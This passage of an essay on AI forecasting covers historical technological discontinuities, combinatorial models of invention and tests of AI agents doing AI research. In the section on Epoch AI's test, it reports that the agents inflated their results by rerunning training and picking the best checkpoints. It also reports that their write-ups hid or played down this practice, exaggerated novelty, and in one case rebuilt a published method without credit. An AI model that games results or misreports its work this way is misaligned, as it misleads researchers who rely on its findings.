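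Kaplan's statement is the best evidence so far that better methods have recently mattered more than larger training runs, and he has seen the figures. It seems to conflict with the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, in which an old invention becomes steadily more valuable as computation grows. Both could be right, because their study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. But Kaplan does not separate the contributions of new ideas, better data and more reinforcement learning with familiar methods. He also considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a company with modest training runs may still have needed enormous numbers of chips to find good algorithms.

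### Spotting a decisive method early

Researchers normally try a new idea on a small network first, because large experiments are expensive. This is the least favourable test for a method whose advantage grows with scale. If the fitted curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, the LSTM and the modern transformer perform equally well at about 10^13 operations, and the LSTM performs better below that. Modern experiments are much larger, but another method could need far more compute before it overtakes the alternative. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory would miss these algorithms if it rejected every idea that failed at small scale.

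Some of the best-funded researchers missed the Chinchilla correction for two years. Byrnes gives two reasons: the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The first reason is reassuring because it means developers found the error fairly soon after it began to matter. The second implies that only a few companies could have found it.

A method that is decisive for AGI might therefore already have been published with a reported gain of only 10 or 20 per cent. Training methods at several sizes and comparing their slopes is one way to distinguish it from those whose gain never grows, but the result may still be unclear. If a new method has an exponent of 0.095, the standard one has 0.093, and the two do equally well at 10^18 operations, the formula for f(C) implies that the new method would need about a third less computation at 10^26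 operations, which is useful but hardly decisive. With an exponent of 0.12, it would need about 60 times less. At 10^19 operations, where a careful laboratory might test it, a method with an exponent of 0.12 would already be ahead by a factor of about 1.7. With an exponent of 0.095, it would be ahead by only 5 per cent, which is easily lost in the noise of tuning.

If developers adopted the better method gradually and kept increasing their training budgets, its advantage would grow over several years. Each new model would be somewhat more efficient than the last, and progress might speed up without a jump at any one release. Forecasters would notice the faster progress some time before they could identify the paper that caused it.

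## How often other technologies have jumped

Forecasters who can't tell which method will be decisive can still ask how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly departed from an established trend. A version updated in March 2021 has the same totals.

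### Choosing and measuring the cases

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty for them. For each one it investigated, it looked for a quantity that people had a natural reason to care about and for which there were usable records. For the cotton gin, one such quantity was the weight of cotton a person could clear of seeds in a day. The group never started or never finished work on about fifty of the suggestions.

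The researchers usually extended each earlier trend in a straight line, or exponentially if progress had curved upwards. They calculated the rate from only the first and last points of the relevant period. They kept the old rate after one jump but switched to the faster rate after two in a row. A researcher then judged which jumps were robust.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
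| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump, of 38 | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with a robust jump, of 38 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 large, robust jumps, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress gained | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
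| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a colossal scale |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A land technology laid under an ocean |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | A steamship about five times as heavy as any before |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A replacement for the first cable, which had failed |
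| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A very large artillery gun |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | An aeroplane with enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A thinner design, from a new theory of bridges |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | A newly discovered source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A rocket with enough range |
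| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of material |

On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or one in a thousand years. The rate is this low partly because some of the trends include long periods in which almost nothing happened. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend. That figure is more relevant to AGI, because the chance that AI will pass a fixed level during a jump depends on how much of the progress comes from jumps, not on how long that progress takes.

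### The atomic bomb and the Atlantic flight

Engineers rate an explosive by the mass of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5, for gunpowder, to around 2. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500. With these rounded figures, the old trend was one doubling every 500 years, and the bomb was worth

log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years

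AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

Early atomic bombs don't appear to have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar, though. In 2014 dollars, one cost about $335 million to make and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 per ton. Including a share of the Manhattan Project's cost for each of the nine bombs built by 1946 raises this to $111,000 per ton. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

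The 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings had a different cause. Ten years earlier, the fastest ocean liners averaged about 26 knots. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at 106 knots. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, in addition to the ten years that had passed, which implies that the record had been rising by only about 0.2 knots a year.

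Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump. But no aeroplane could yet fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and when one could, the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed all at once. Long-range rockets caused a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it travels at about 7,000 knots. Anyone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted that jump.

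AI could follow the same pattern if its skills improve steadily but it can't do whole jobs until it gains one missing ability, such as continual learning.

### Whether AI should be an exception

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AGI is unusually likely to arrive with a large jump. It found none that justified putting the probability above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considers the question open. At the time, it had verified only about five examples of large jumps. After finishing the count, Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, so "extremely low" is probably too strong. AI Impacts' criticism of the arguments doesn't depend on the exact rate.

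One of those arguments is that a company with a single AGI could immediately run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore only amplify a jump that has some other cause. Another argument is that evolution got from apes to humans in a short time, with modest changes to the brain. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for the abilities humans excel at, such as science. AI developers do aim at useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss an enormous improvement that is easy to make.

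### Hanson's case for many small advances

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the late 2000s that AI will progress mainly through many small innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he points out that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen unevenly since about 1800, but that the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He adds that big ideas need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. He thinks intelligence itself consists mostly of many specialized tools, so improving any one adds little to the whole.

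Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. Suppose AGI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about half a per cent every year, starting now. If it depends on a hundred successive steps that take two years each on average, the total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only

2 × √100 = 20 years

and arrival next year is practically impossible. Hanson believed AGI was at least a century away. The progress of recent years makes that look far too long, but a forecaster can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about the size of its steps. He said AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, from 2023, he still held that very lumpy advances are quite rare.

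His most concrete evidence is citations. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations, c, by the average for its field and year, c₀:

relative citations = c ÷ c₀

Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average gives a score of 5 both to a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 and to one with 10 citations in a field that averages 2. After this adjustment, the fields had nearly the same distribution, so a paper with five times the average was about equally rare in all of them. Hanson infers that research is about equally lumpy in every field, even mathematics, which people imagine as consisting of a few powerful results.

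He did not measure machine learning separately, but he said that unusually unequal citation counts among recent machine-learning papers would change his mind, and predicted that nobody would find them. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked the general pattern on a larger scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and found that many fields have similar distributions but quite a few don't.

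The citation distribution that different fields share is still very unequal. It is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of citations follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has a variance of 1.3, about what Radicchi and colleagues fitted, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 12 per cent of all citations and the top 10 per cent receive about 44 per cent. Hanson's evidence therefore counts against the idea that AI is exceptional, but it doesn't show that every advance is small.

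Citations show how researchers distribute their attention. They don't measure how much a method improves a system, and they miss work that companies keep secret. They may also reflect only a paper's rank within its field. If the best paper in every field gets fifty times the average number of citations, the citation distributions will match even if one field's best paper was worth a hundred times more than another's. Hanson accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely without further evidence. Gains in language-model efficiency seem more concentrated than citations suggest, since the transformer accounts for most of the reconstructed total.

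The rapid fall in image recognition error rates after 2012 looks harder for Hanson to explain, but AlexNet was at most about six years ahead of trend, and part of the improvement came from using more computation. In a large field, some area will also always be advancing unusually fast. The largest departure from trend that AI Impacts noticed in its chess data, which covers 1984 to 2018, was about four or five years.

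### Thresholds

Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample to gradual progress, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Engineers can improve a bomb many times without getting any yield, then get 20 kilotons from the next improvement. If general intelligence also works only when all its parts are in place, steady research could go years without impressive results before producing AGI.

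AI Impacts doubts that the critical mass explains why the atomic bomb was such a large jump. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so even a bomb with no minimum size would have been far more powerful per kilogram than conventional explosives. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States began to build the bomb almost as soon as physicists realized it was feasible. If a small bomb had been possible, the Americans might still have gone straight to a big one. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* notes that learning to produce uranium and plutonium on a large scale was also a substantial part of the technical progress.

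These replies explain one case but don't rule out thresholds in general. The Atlantic crossings of 1919 and 1957 did depend on thresholds. The weakness of the threshold argument for AI is that incomplete systems already work. Half a critical mass doesn't explode, but an LLM that can't learn continually can still write software.

### Metrics and samples

The choice of measure can create or remove a jump. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a 1,400-word message would take nine and a half days, about as long as by ship. The cable was therefore thousands of years ahead of the previous trend for short messages but no improvement for long ones. The curve assumed for past progress also matters. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better.

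AI Impacts found that jumps are much more common in some kinds of measure than in others:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more, per trend | Jumps of 100 years or more, per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as superconducting temperature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product at its main purpose | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
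| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. A broad index of AI capability resembles the third row more than the first. This is a weak reason to expect fewer jumps in it than the overall average, because the third row has only six trends.

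The sample favours jumps because AI Impacts went looking for them, so the group treats its finding that 32 per cent of trends had a large, robust jump as an upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in the question. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 12 had undergone a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 of 50, which he raised to roughly a tenth to allow for real jumps with poor data. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight technologies on his list. Sempere had called seven of them plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three, which fits his guess of a third fairly well.

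Sempere then raised the chance for AI to 30 per cent, a rough judgement that he admits was unprincipled. A commenter gave a reason for a lower figure. If a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million, that 10,000-fold leap would have equalled only about four years of progress, because computation was then growing about tenfold a year.

### Sudden emergence and explosive growth

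Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from explosive growth after it emerges. With sudden emergence, the best systems before AGI are much weaker than it. With explosive growth, AGI may arrive gradually, but it then speeds up further progress enormously.

The historical base rates are more useful for judging the first possibility than the second, because AI Impacts counted single advances that outran their trend, and an explosion could consist entirely of small advances that follow each other faster and faster. Hanson expects something like this. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may double every few months after a transition of roughly a decade, even though single innovations are typically tiny compared with the economy.

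People often confuse jumps with feedback loops when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was referring to the chain reaction inside a single pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.99 others to split on average, but at 1.01 it becomes about 21,000 times as strong after a thousand rounds. This is an analogy for AI that improves itself, and the 7,000-year jump in explosive power is not evidence that AI would follow this pattern. Other feedback loops would be better evidence. AI Impacts notes that these are common and rarely run far enough to dominate events, but it has not counted them the way it counted jumps.

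Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the new materials of the late 1980s and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

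### Large jumps from old methods

AI Impacts counted jumps in performance, whether they came from a new principle or a bigger budget. Its counts are therefore direct evidence about breaks in the trend but only weak evidence about breaks in methods. Of the ten large events, only nuclear weapons and the new superconductors depended closely on a recent surprise in basic science. The *Great Eastern* was mostly a matter of building a bigger ship, and the Paris Gun's shells may have flown so high only because the German army accepted poor accuracy in exchange for range. The second Atlantic cable used the same idea as the first.

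New methods often produced no jump. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment, but American deaths from syphilis show no sudden drop equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, partly because the previous drug already worked. Telecommunications went from copper wires to optical fibre, but its main measure of performance improved smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

Because large jumps are rare, the record therefore counts mainly against the "one algorithm" argument for a break in methods. AI Impacts' count would not include a new algorithm that started out slightly worse than the transformer and took ten years to overtake it.

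## Mathematical models of invention by combination

Several of the largest jumps in the history of technology, such as laying the land telegraph under an ocean, came from combining familiar parts. Economists and biologists have modeled this kind of invention mathematically, with every new thing made from things that already exist. Their models help explain how a field could have published all the parts of AGI without anyone knowing when they will be combined.

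The difficulty starts with counting. Forty methods can form

40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs

40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880 triples

and about 5.6 billion sets of twelve, which is the number of parts in the table for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A laboratory that tested 1,000 combinations a year would finish the pairs in under a year, the triples in ten years and the sets of twelve in more than five million years. Even these figures ignore the many ways of joining the same parts.

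But the length of a search also depends on how many combinations work. If k out of N combinations are useful and a laboratory tries them in random order, it needs on average

(N + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

tests to find the first useful one. With one useful triple among the 9,880, that is about 4,940 tests. With 99 useful triples, it is about 99. A complete list of published methods gives N but says almost nothing about k. For LLMs k may be fairly large, since DeepSeek and Moonshot reached the same score on a hard mathematics test with different kinds of attention and different residual connections.

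Researchers don't search at random either. They usually start from a system that works, try each available method on it, keep the best one and repeat. To choose twelve methods out of forty this way takes only

40 + 39 + … + 29 = 414

tests. The shortcut works if each partial combination is already better than the one before. If the twelve methods are useless until all of them are in place, the laboratory is back to 5.6 billion.

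### Weitzman's limit on growth

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made combination central to a theory of economic growth. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to plant breeding at an agricultural station, which crosses existing varieties to get new ones and can then cross those too.

In a simple version of the model, each pair of ideas has a probability π of producing a useful new idea, and researchers test every new pair as soon as it becomes available. If they start with A(0) ideas, the total after each round is

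A(t+1) = A(0) + π × A(t) × (A(t) − 1) ÷ 2

Starting from 40 ideas, the outcome depends heavily on π:

| Round | Ideas if 1% of pairs succeed | Ideas if 3% of pairs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 48 | 63 |
| 2 | 51 | 99 |
| 3 | 53 | 187 |
| 4 | 54 | 559 |
| 5 | 54 | 4,722 |

A new idea can be paired with every existing one. If a field has 40 ideas and 1 per cent of pairs produce another, each new idea leads to about 0.4 more, so growth stops at around 55 ideas. At 3 per cent, each new idea leads to 1.2 more, and that number rises as ideas accumulate. A modest difference in how often combinations work could therefore determine whether a field stagnates or grows explosively.

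However, the explosion requires an enormous amount of testing. In the 3 per cent case, researchers have to test about 139,000 pairs in the fifth round and 11 million in the sixth. If they can test only 1,000 a round, they get about 30 new ideas each time, however many untested pairs remain. In Weitzman's full model, the chance of success also depends on how much society spends on each candidate, and long-run growth settles at a rate that depends on research spending. He concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since there will always be plenty of candidates.

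This would explain why the companies with the most computing power have an advantage even when everyone reads the same papers. It also implies that forecasters should give the number of experiments as much weight as the number of published methods.

More tests don't necessarily bring proportionally better results, though. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats the value of each combination as a random draw and asks how good the best one is. If high values are exponentially rare, the best of N draws is worth about

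ln N

on a scale where the average draw is worth 1. A thousand tests then give a best result of about 6.9 and ten thousand give about 9.2, so ten times the testing improves the best result by a third. Combining n parts in every possible way gives 2ⁿ combinations, but the best is worth only about 0.69n. Under these assumptions, an explosion in the number of combinations produces steady growth in what they achieve.

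The result changes if extreme values are more common. With a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value x falls as 1/x², the best value found grows with the square root of N, so a tenfold increase in N makes it about 3.2 times as good. Most of the measured gain in language-model efficiency came from one or two changes, which looks more like the Pareto distribution, but a handful of innovations is too few to tell the distributions apart.

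### Circuits built from circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) studied how a search can succeed among an enormous number of combinations. They programmed a computer to invent logic circuits, which take ones and zeros as input and produce ones and zeros as output.

The program started with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. At each step it chose up to twelve existing circuits, wired them together at random, and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two binary numbers. If the new circuit came closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer gates, the program stored it as a single component for use in later circuits. The new circuit also replaced the one it improved on wherever that one was in use.

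Within 250,000 steps, different runs of the basic experiment had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, compare 3-bit numbers and combine eight inputs in various ways. A more focused experiment produced an 8-bit adder. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and the number of possible functions of that size is

2^(9 × 2^16) ≈ 10^177,554

Random search would almost never find an 8-bit adder. The program succeeded because it could reach the adder through simpler circuits that were already worth keeping.

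Arthur and Polak tested this by changing the list of goals:

| Goals | Result |
|---|---|
| A short list leading up to addition | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The full, varied list | In some runs, no 4-bit adder until after 675,000 steps |
| The short list without the full adder | No 2-bit adder in a million steps |

A full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, is the natural building block for larger adders. When no goal rewarded building a full adder, the program rarely kept the circuits that led to one. The short list also had a drawback, because it left the program with a narrower range of components for other purposes.

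Inventions arrived in bursts although the procedure never changed. After the program found a circuit for OR (which outputs 1 if either input is 1), versions for three, four and five inputs soon followed. Most circuits were of little use for building others, but a few became components of dozens. The order of discovery also varied between runs. In some, the program invented logical implication before negation, which is simpler, and used implication in many later circuits until versions with fewer parts replaced them.

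So a cluster of advances in AI would be poor evidence that someone had discovered a new principle. Researchers might just have found a combination that many other combinations needed. The transformer may be an example, since researchers soon applied it to images as well as text.

It is harder to say whether the route to AGI resembles the route to an adder. LLM developers are rewarded for partial success, because each improved model earns money and scores higher on tests. But a missing ability might depend on several changes that make a model no better, or even worse, until all of them are present. Arthur and Polak also found that their method did poorly on randomly generated goals. It worked best when complicated functions repeated the patterns of simpler ones, just as adding long numbers repeats the addition of single digits.

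### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The space shuttle was not in the adjacent possible in 1800, because nobody had rockets to build it from. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, of which Kauffman is a co-author, express the idea as an equation:

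M(t+1) − M(t) = P × Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M is the number of kinds of goods in the economy. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and Pαᵢ is the chance that one such choice leads to a useful new good. This chance stays the same or falls as i increases. The sum starts at i = 1 because people can also invent by modifying a single good.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analysed a version with chance in it, setting αᵢ = αⁱ. The sum then simplifies to

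new items per step = P × ((1 + α)^M − 1)

In their example, P = 1 and α = 0.01. In each step, a single item has about a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, a given pair 1 in 10,000, and a given triple 1 in a million. The economy starts with 10 items and at first produces a new one about every ten steps. With 100 items it produces 1.7 per step, and with 500 it produces 144.

The average wait for the next item is 1 divided by this rate, so adding up the waits gives the average time to reach any size:

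| Items | Steps needed, with combination | Steps needed, modifying single items only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 72 |
| 50 | 147 | 165 |
| 100 | 195 | 235 |
| 200 | 227 | 304 |
| 500 | 241.0 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 241.7 | 466 |

The first ten new items take 67 steps, and the last 500 take less than one. Steel and colleagues calculate that the number of items becomes infinite after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12. No new kind of part appears when growth takes off, and the chances of success stay the same throughout. At the start, 96 per cent of new items come from modifying a single existing item, but by the time there are 200 items, more than two-thirds come from combining existing ones.

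Three assumptions produce this shape. The most important is that every possible set of items gets a new chance to produce an invention at every step. The explosion doesn't depend on very large combinations, since it came after about 250 steps even when Steel and colleagues limited sets to four items in their simulations. But 500 items form about 2.6 billion sets of four, and the equation assumes that inventors can try them all.

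The equation also keeps the chance of success constant, but in a real field researchers may find the easy combinations first, so that later ones succeed less often. Explosive growth requires that old items not disappear too quickly. When Steel and colleagues gave each item about a 1 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, the number of items exploded in seven of ten simulations and fell to zero in the other three.

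*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) examstines the effect of such losses in more detail ("TAP" is short for the theory of the adjacent possible). In one case with two starting items, growth explodes after 85 steps without losses and after 327 steps if 0.49 per cent of items disappear per step. If 1 per cent disappear, growth never explodes. The boundary between these outcomes is 0.5 per cent, and only a rate just below it delays the explosion for long.

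They also made modifying single items much easier than combining several. The number of items then grows by a steady 1 per cent a step for about 210 steps before it explodes. A forecaster who extended the exponential trend would be right for 200 steps and then, with essentially no warning, very wrong. If AI progress worked like this, a smooth record would be little reassurance that future progress would also be smooth.

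The equation's weak point is its assumption of unlimited testing. Cortês and colleagues suggest that a limited number of inventors might moderate the explosion, but leave that version of the equation for later work. It would be close to Weitzman's model, in which the same limit turns an explosion into ordinary growth. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that the ageing of older items can also prevent the explosion in some versions. Because the equation describes the number of items and not their value, the number of AI methods could explode while the best system improved only gradually, as in Jones's calculation.

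Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years and that a take-off was bound to happen eventually, so nothing special about eighteenth-century England is needed to explain it. With suitable parameters, their model roughly reproduces world economic output from AD 1 to 2015.

This is a weak test. The model has nine parameters, uses historical estimates of population growth, and has only one take-off to match. It starts in AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds of goods, whereas Steel and colleagues suggest that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools three millennia earlier. A larger starting number would require a much lower chance of success to delay the explosion until the nineteenth century. The fit shows only that combination could have caused the Industrial Revolution.

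### Combinations in patents and papers

Patents offer more direct evidence of how people invent. The US Patent Office gives every patent one or more codes for the technologies it involves, so researchers can treat a patent as a combination of codes. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed the records from 1790 to 2010 and divided patents into those that refine a combination already in the records and those that introduce a new one. The share of each kind stayed constant, while the creation of new codes slowed markedly.

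American inventors therefore kept finding new combinations even as they added fewer building blocks. This supports the view that a field can keep producing new things without new kinds of parts. It is weaker evidence about any particular invention, because codes can be so broad that an invention based on a new idea might still fall under old ones. Patents also leave out most failed attempts, so they can't show what fraction of combinations work, and Weitzman's model depends on that fraction.

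Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee, Michael Stringer and Ben Jones did something similar for science in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), using 17.9 million papers from all fields. They took every pair of journals in a paper's list of references and compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random:

z = (observed frequency − expected frequency) ÷ standard deviation

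A high z means scientists often cite the two journals together, and a negative z means the pairing is unusual. The researchers gave each paper one score for its typical pair and another for its most unusual pairs. They called a paper a "hit" if it was among the most cited 5 per cent of papers in its field and year.

| References | Share of papers that were hits |
|---|---|
| Mostly conventional, with some unusual pairs | About 9% |
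| Mostly conventional, without unusual pairs | Just under 6% |
| Less conventional, with unusual pairs | Just over 5% |
| Less conventional, without unusual pairs | About 2% |

The most successful kind of paper added a few unusual combinations to a base of very ordinary ones. Teams were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

The transformer roughly fits this description, but the measure would probably miss it, because its boldest step was to remove recurrence and nearly all of its sources came from the same few research communities. The study also can't show that unusual references make a paper successful, because better-funded or more ambitious scientists may both read more widely and write more highly cited papers. Even in the best category, about 91 per cent of papers were not hits, so the pattern helps little in choosing which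 combination to back.

### Whether AI can do the searching

If testing is the bottleneck, AI agents that write and run experiments could relieve it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether such agents can find a good new training method by themselves. Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently published, as the standard for comparison.

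SDPO itself combines reinforcement learning with distillation. In ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model that writes a faulty program gets a low score, which doesn't show where the fault is. In distillation, a stronger model can judge every token, but the developer needs to have one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains how SDPO avoids both problems by using the model as its own teacher. After a failed attempt, the model receives the error message and recalculates how likely each token of its original answer would have been. If it first gave a token a probability of 60 per cent and now gives it 5 per cent, the token was probably part of the mistake, and training makes it less likely. The extra feedback takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write a second answer.

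Reinforcement learning and distillation are much older than SDPO, and both are in the table of parts for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent could therefore have matched the human result without any new kind of component.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data did not include the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each. Their task was to beat a strong existing method without internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods in Sol's training data. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

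Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If the scores of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check their findings, which would use up some of the testing capacity the agents were supposed to add.

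GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still fell short of its result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the paper's result when Epoch gave it the text. Much of the difficulty was therefore in making an idea work, as Weitzman's model would suggest.

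The test covers only one problem, and the standard was high because SDPO is a published success, which most human attempts to invent a training method never produce. Nobody can say how far the agents were behind human researchers without knowing how those researchers would do with the same budget. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

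Other researchers have found similar limits. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents improve a training procedure without internet access. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. Anthropic made a compatible claim in June 2026, saying that Claude could handle the incremental work *between* major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

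Automated search has succeeded where each test was quick and the score was hard to dispute. Google researchers reported one of the clearest cases in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Their program started from a standard optimizer, AdamW, and repeatedly changed, added or removed lines of code. It tested the variants on tiny training tasks and kept the best. After the researchers simplified the winner, they had a new optimizer, Lion, whose main step is

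change in each weight = −η × sign(β × momentum + (1 − β) × gradient)

where η is the learning rate and β sets how much the past counts. Because it uses only the sign, every weight moves by the same amount. (Muon does something similar for whole directions in a matrix of weights.) Lion needed up to five times less computation than the usual optimizer to pretrain one kind of image model. For language models it was about as good as Adam or somewhat better. Momentum and sign-based updates were both old, so a computer had found a useful recombination.

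More recent systems can search for better code as well as better formulas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong essay, describes TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026 that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. The essay reports that the system improved graphics-processor code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, beating the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The experts who had set the task said that the system used a similar strategy to the best humans but executed it better. The essay contrasts this with Muon, which came from human research and cut the training time of a small language model by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

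An automated search can also choose the wrong methods if it relies on small tests. Chen, Liang and colleagues found that the optimizers that did best on tiny tasks often did worse on larger ones, so they had to check the most promising programs on progressively bigger models. Such checks become very expensive for a method whose advantage grows with scale. An AI system could propose thousands of these methods in a day, but a company might be able to afford full-sized tests of only a few.

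## The argument that AGI needs an undiscovered kind of algorithm

A search through known methods, whether by people or AI agents, can lead to AGI only if the necessary methods are among them. Steven Byrnes thinks the most important one hasn't been discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that the human brain contains it and LLMs don't, and that whoever discovers it will soon have superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

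### Byrnes's case, step by step

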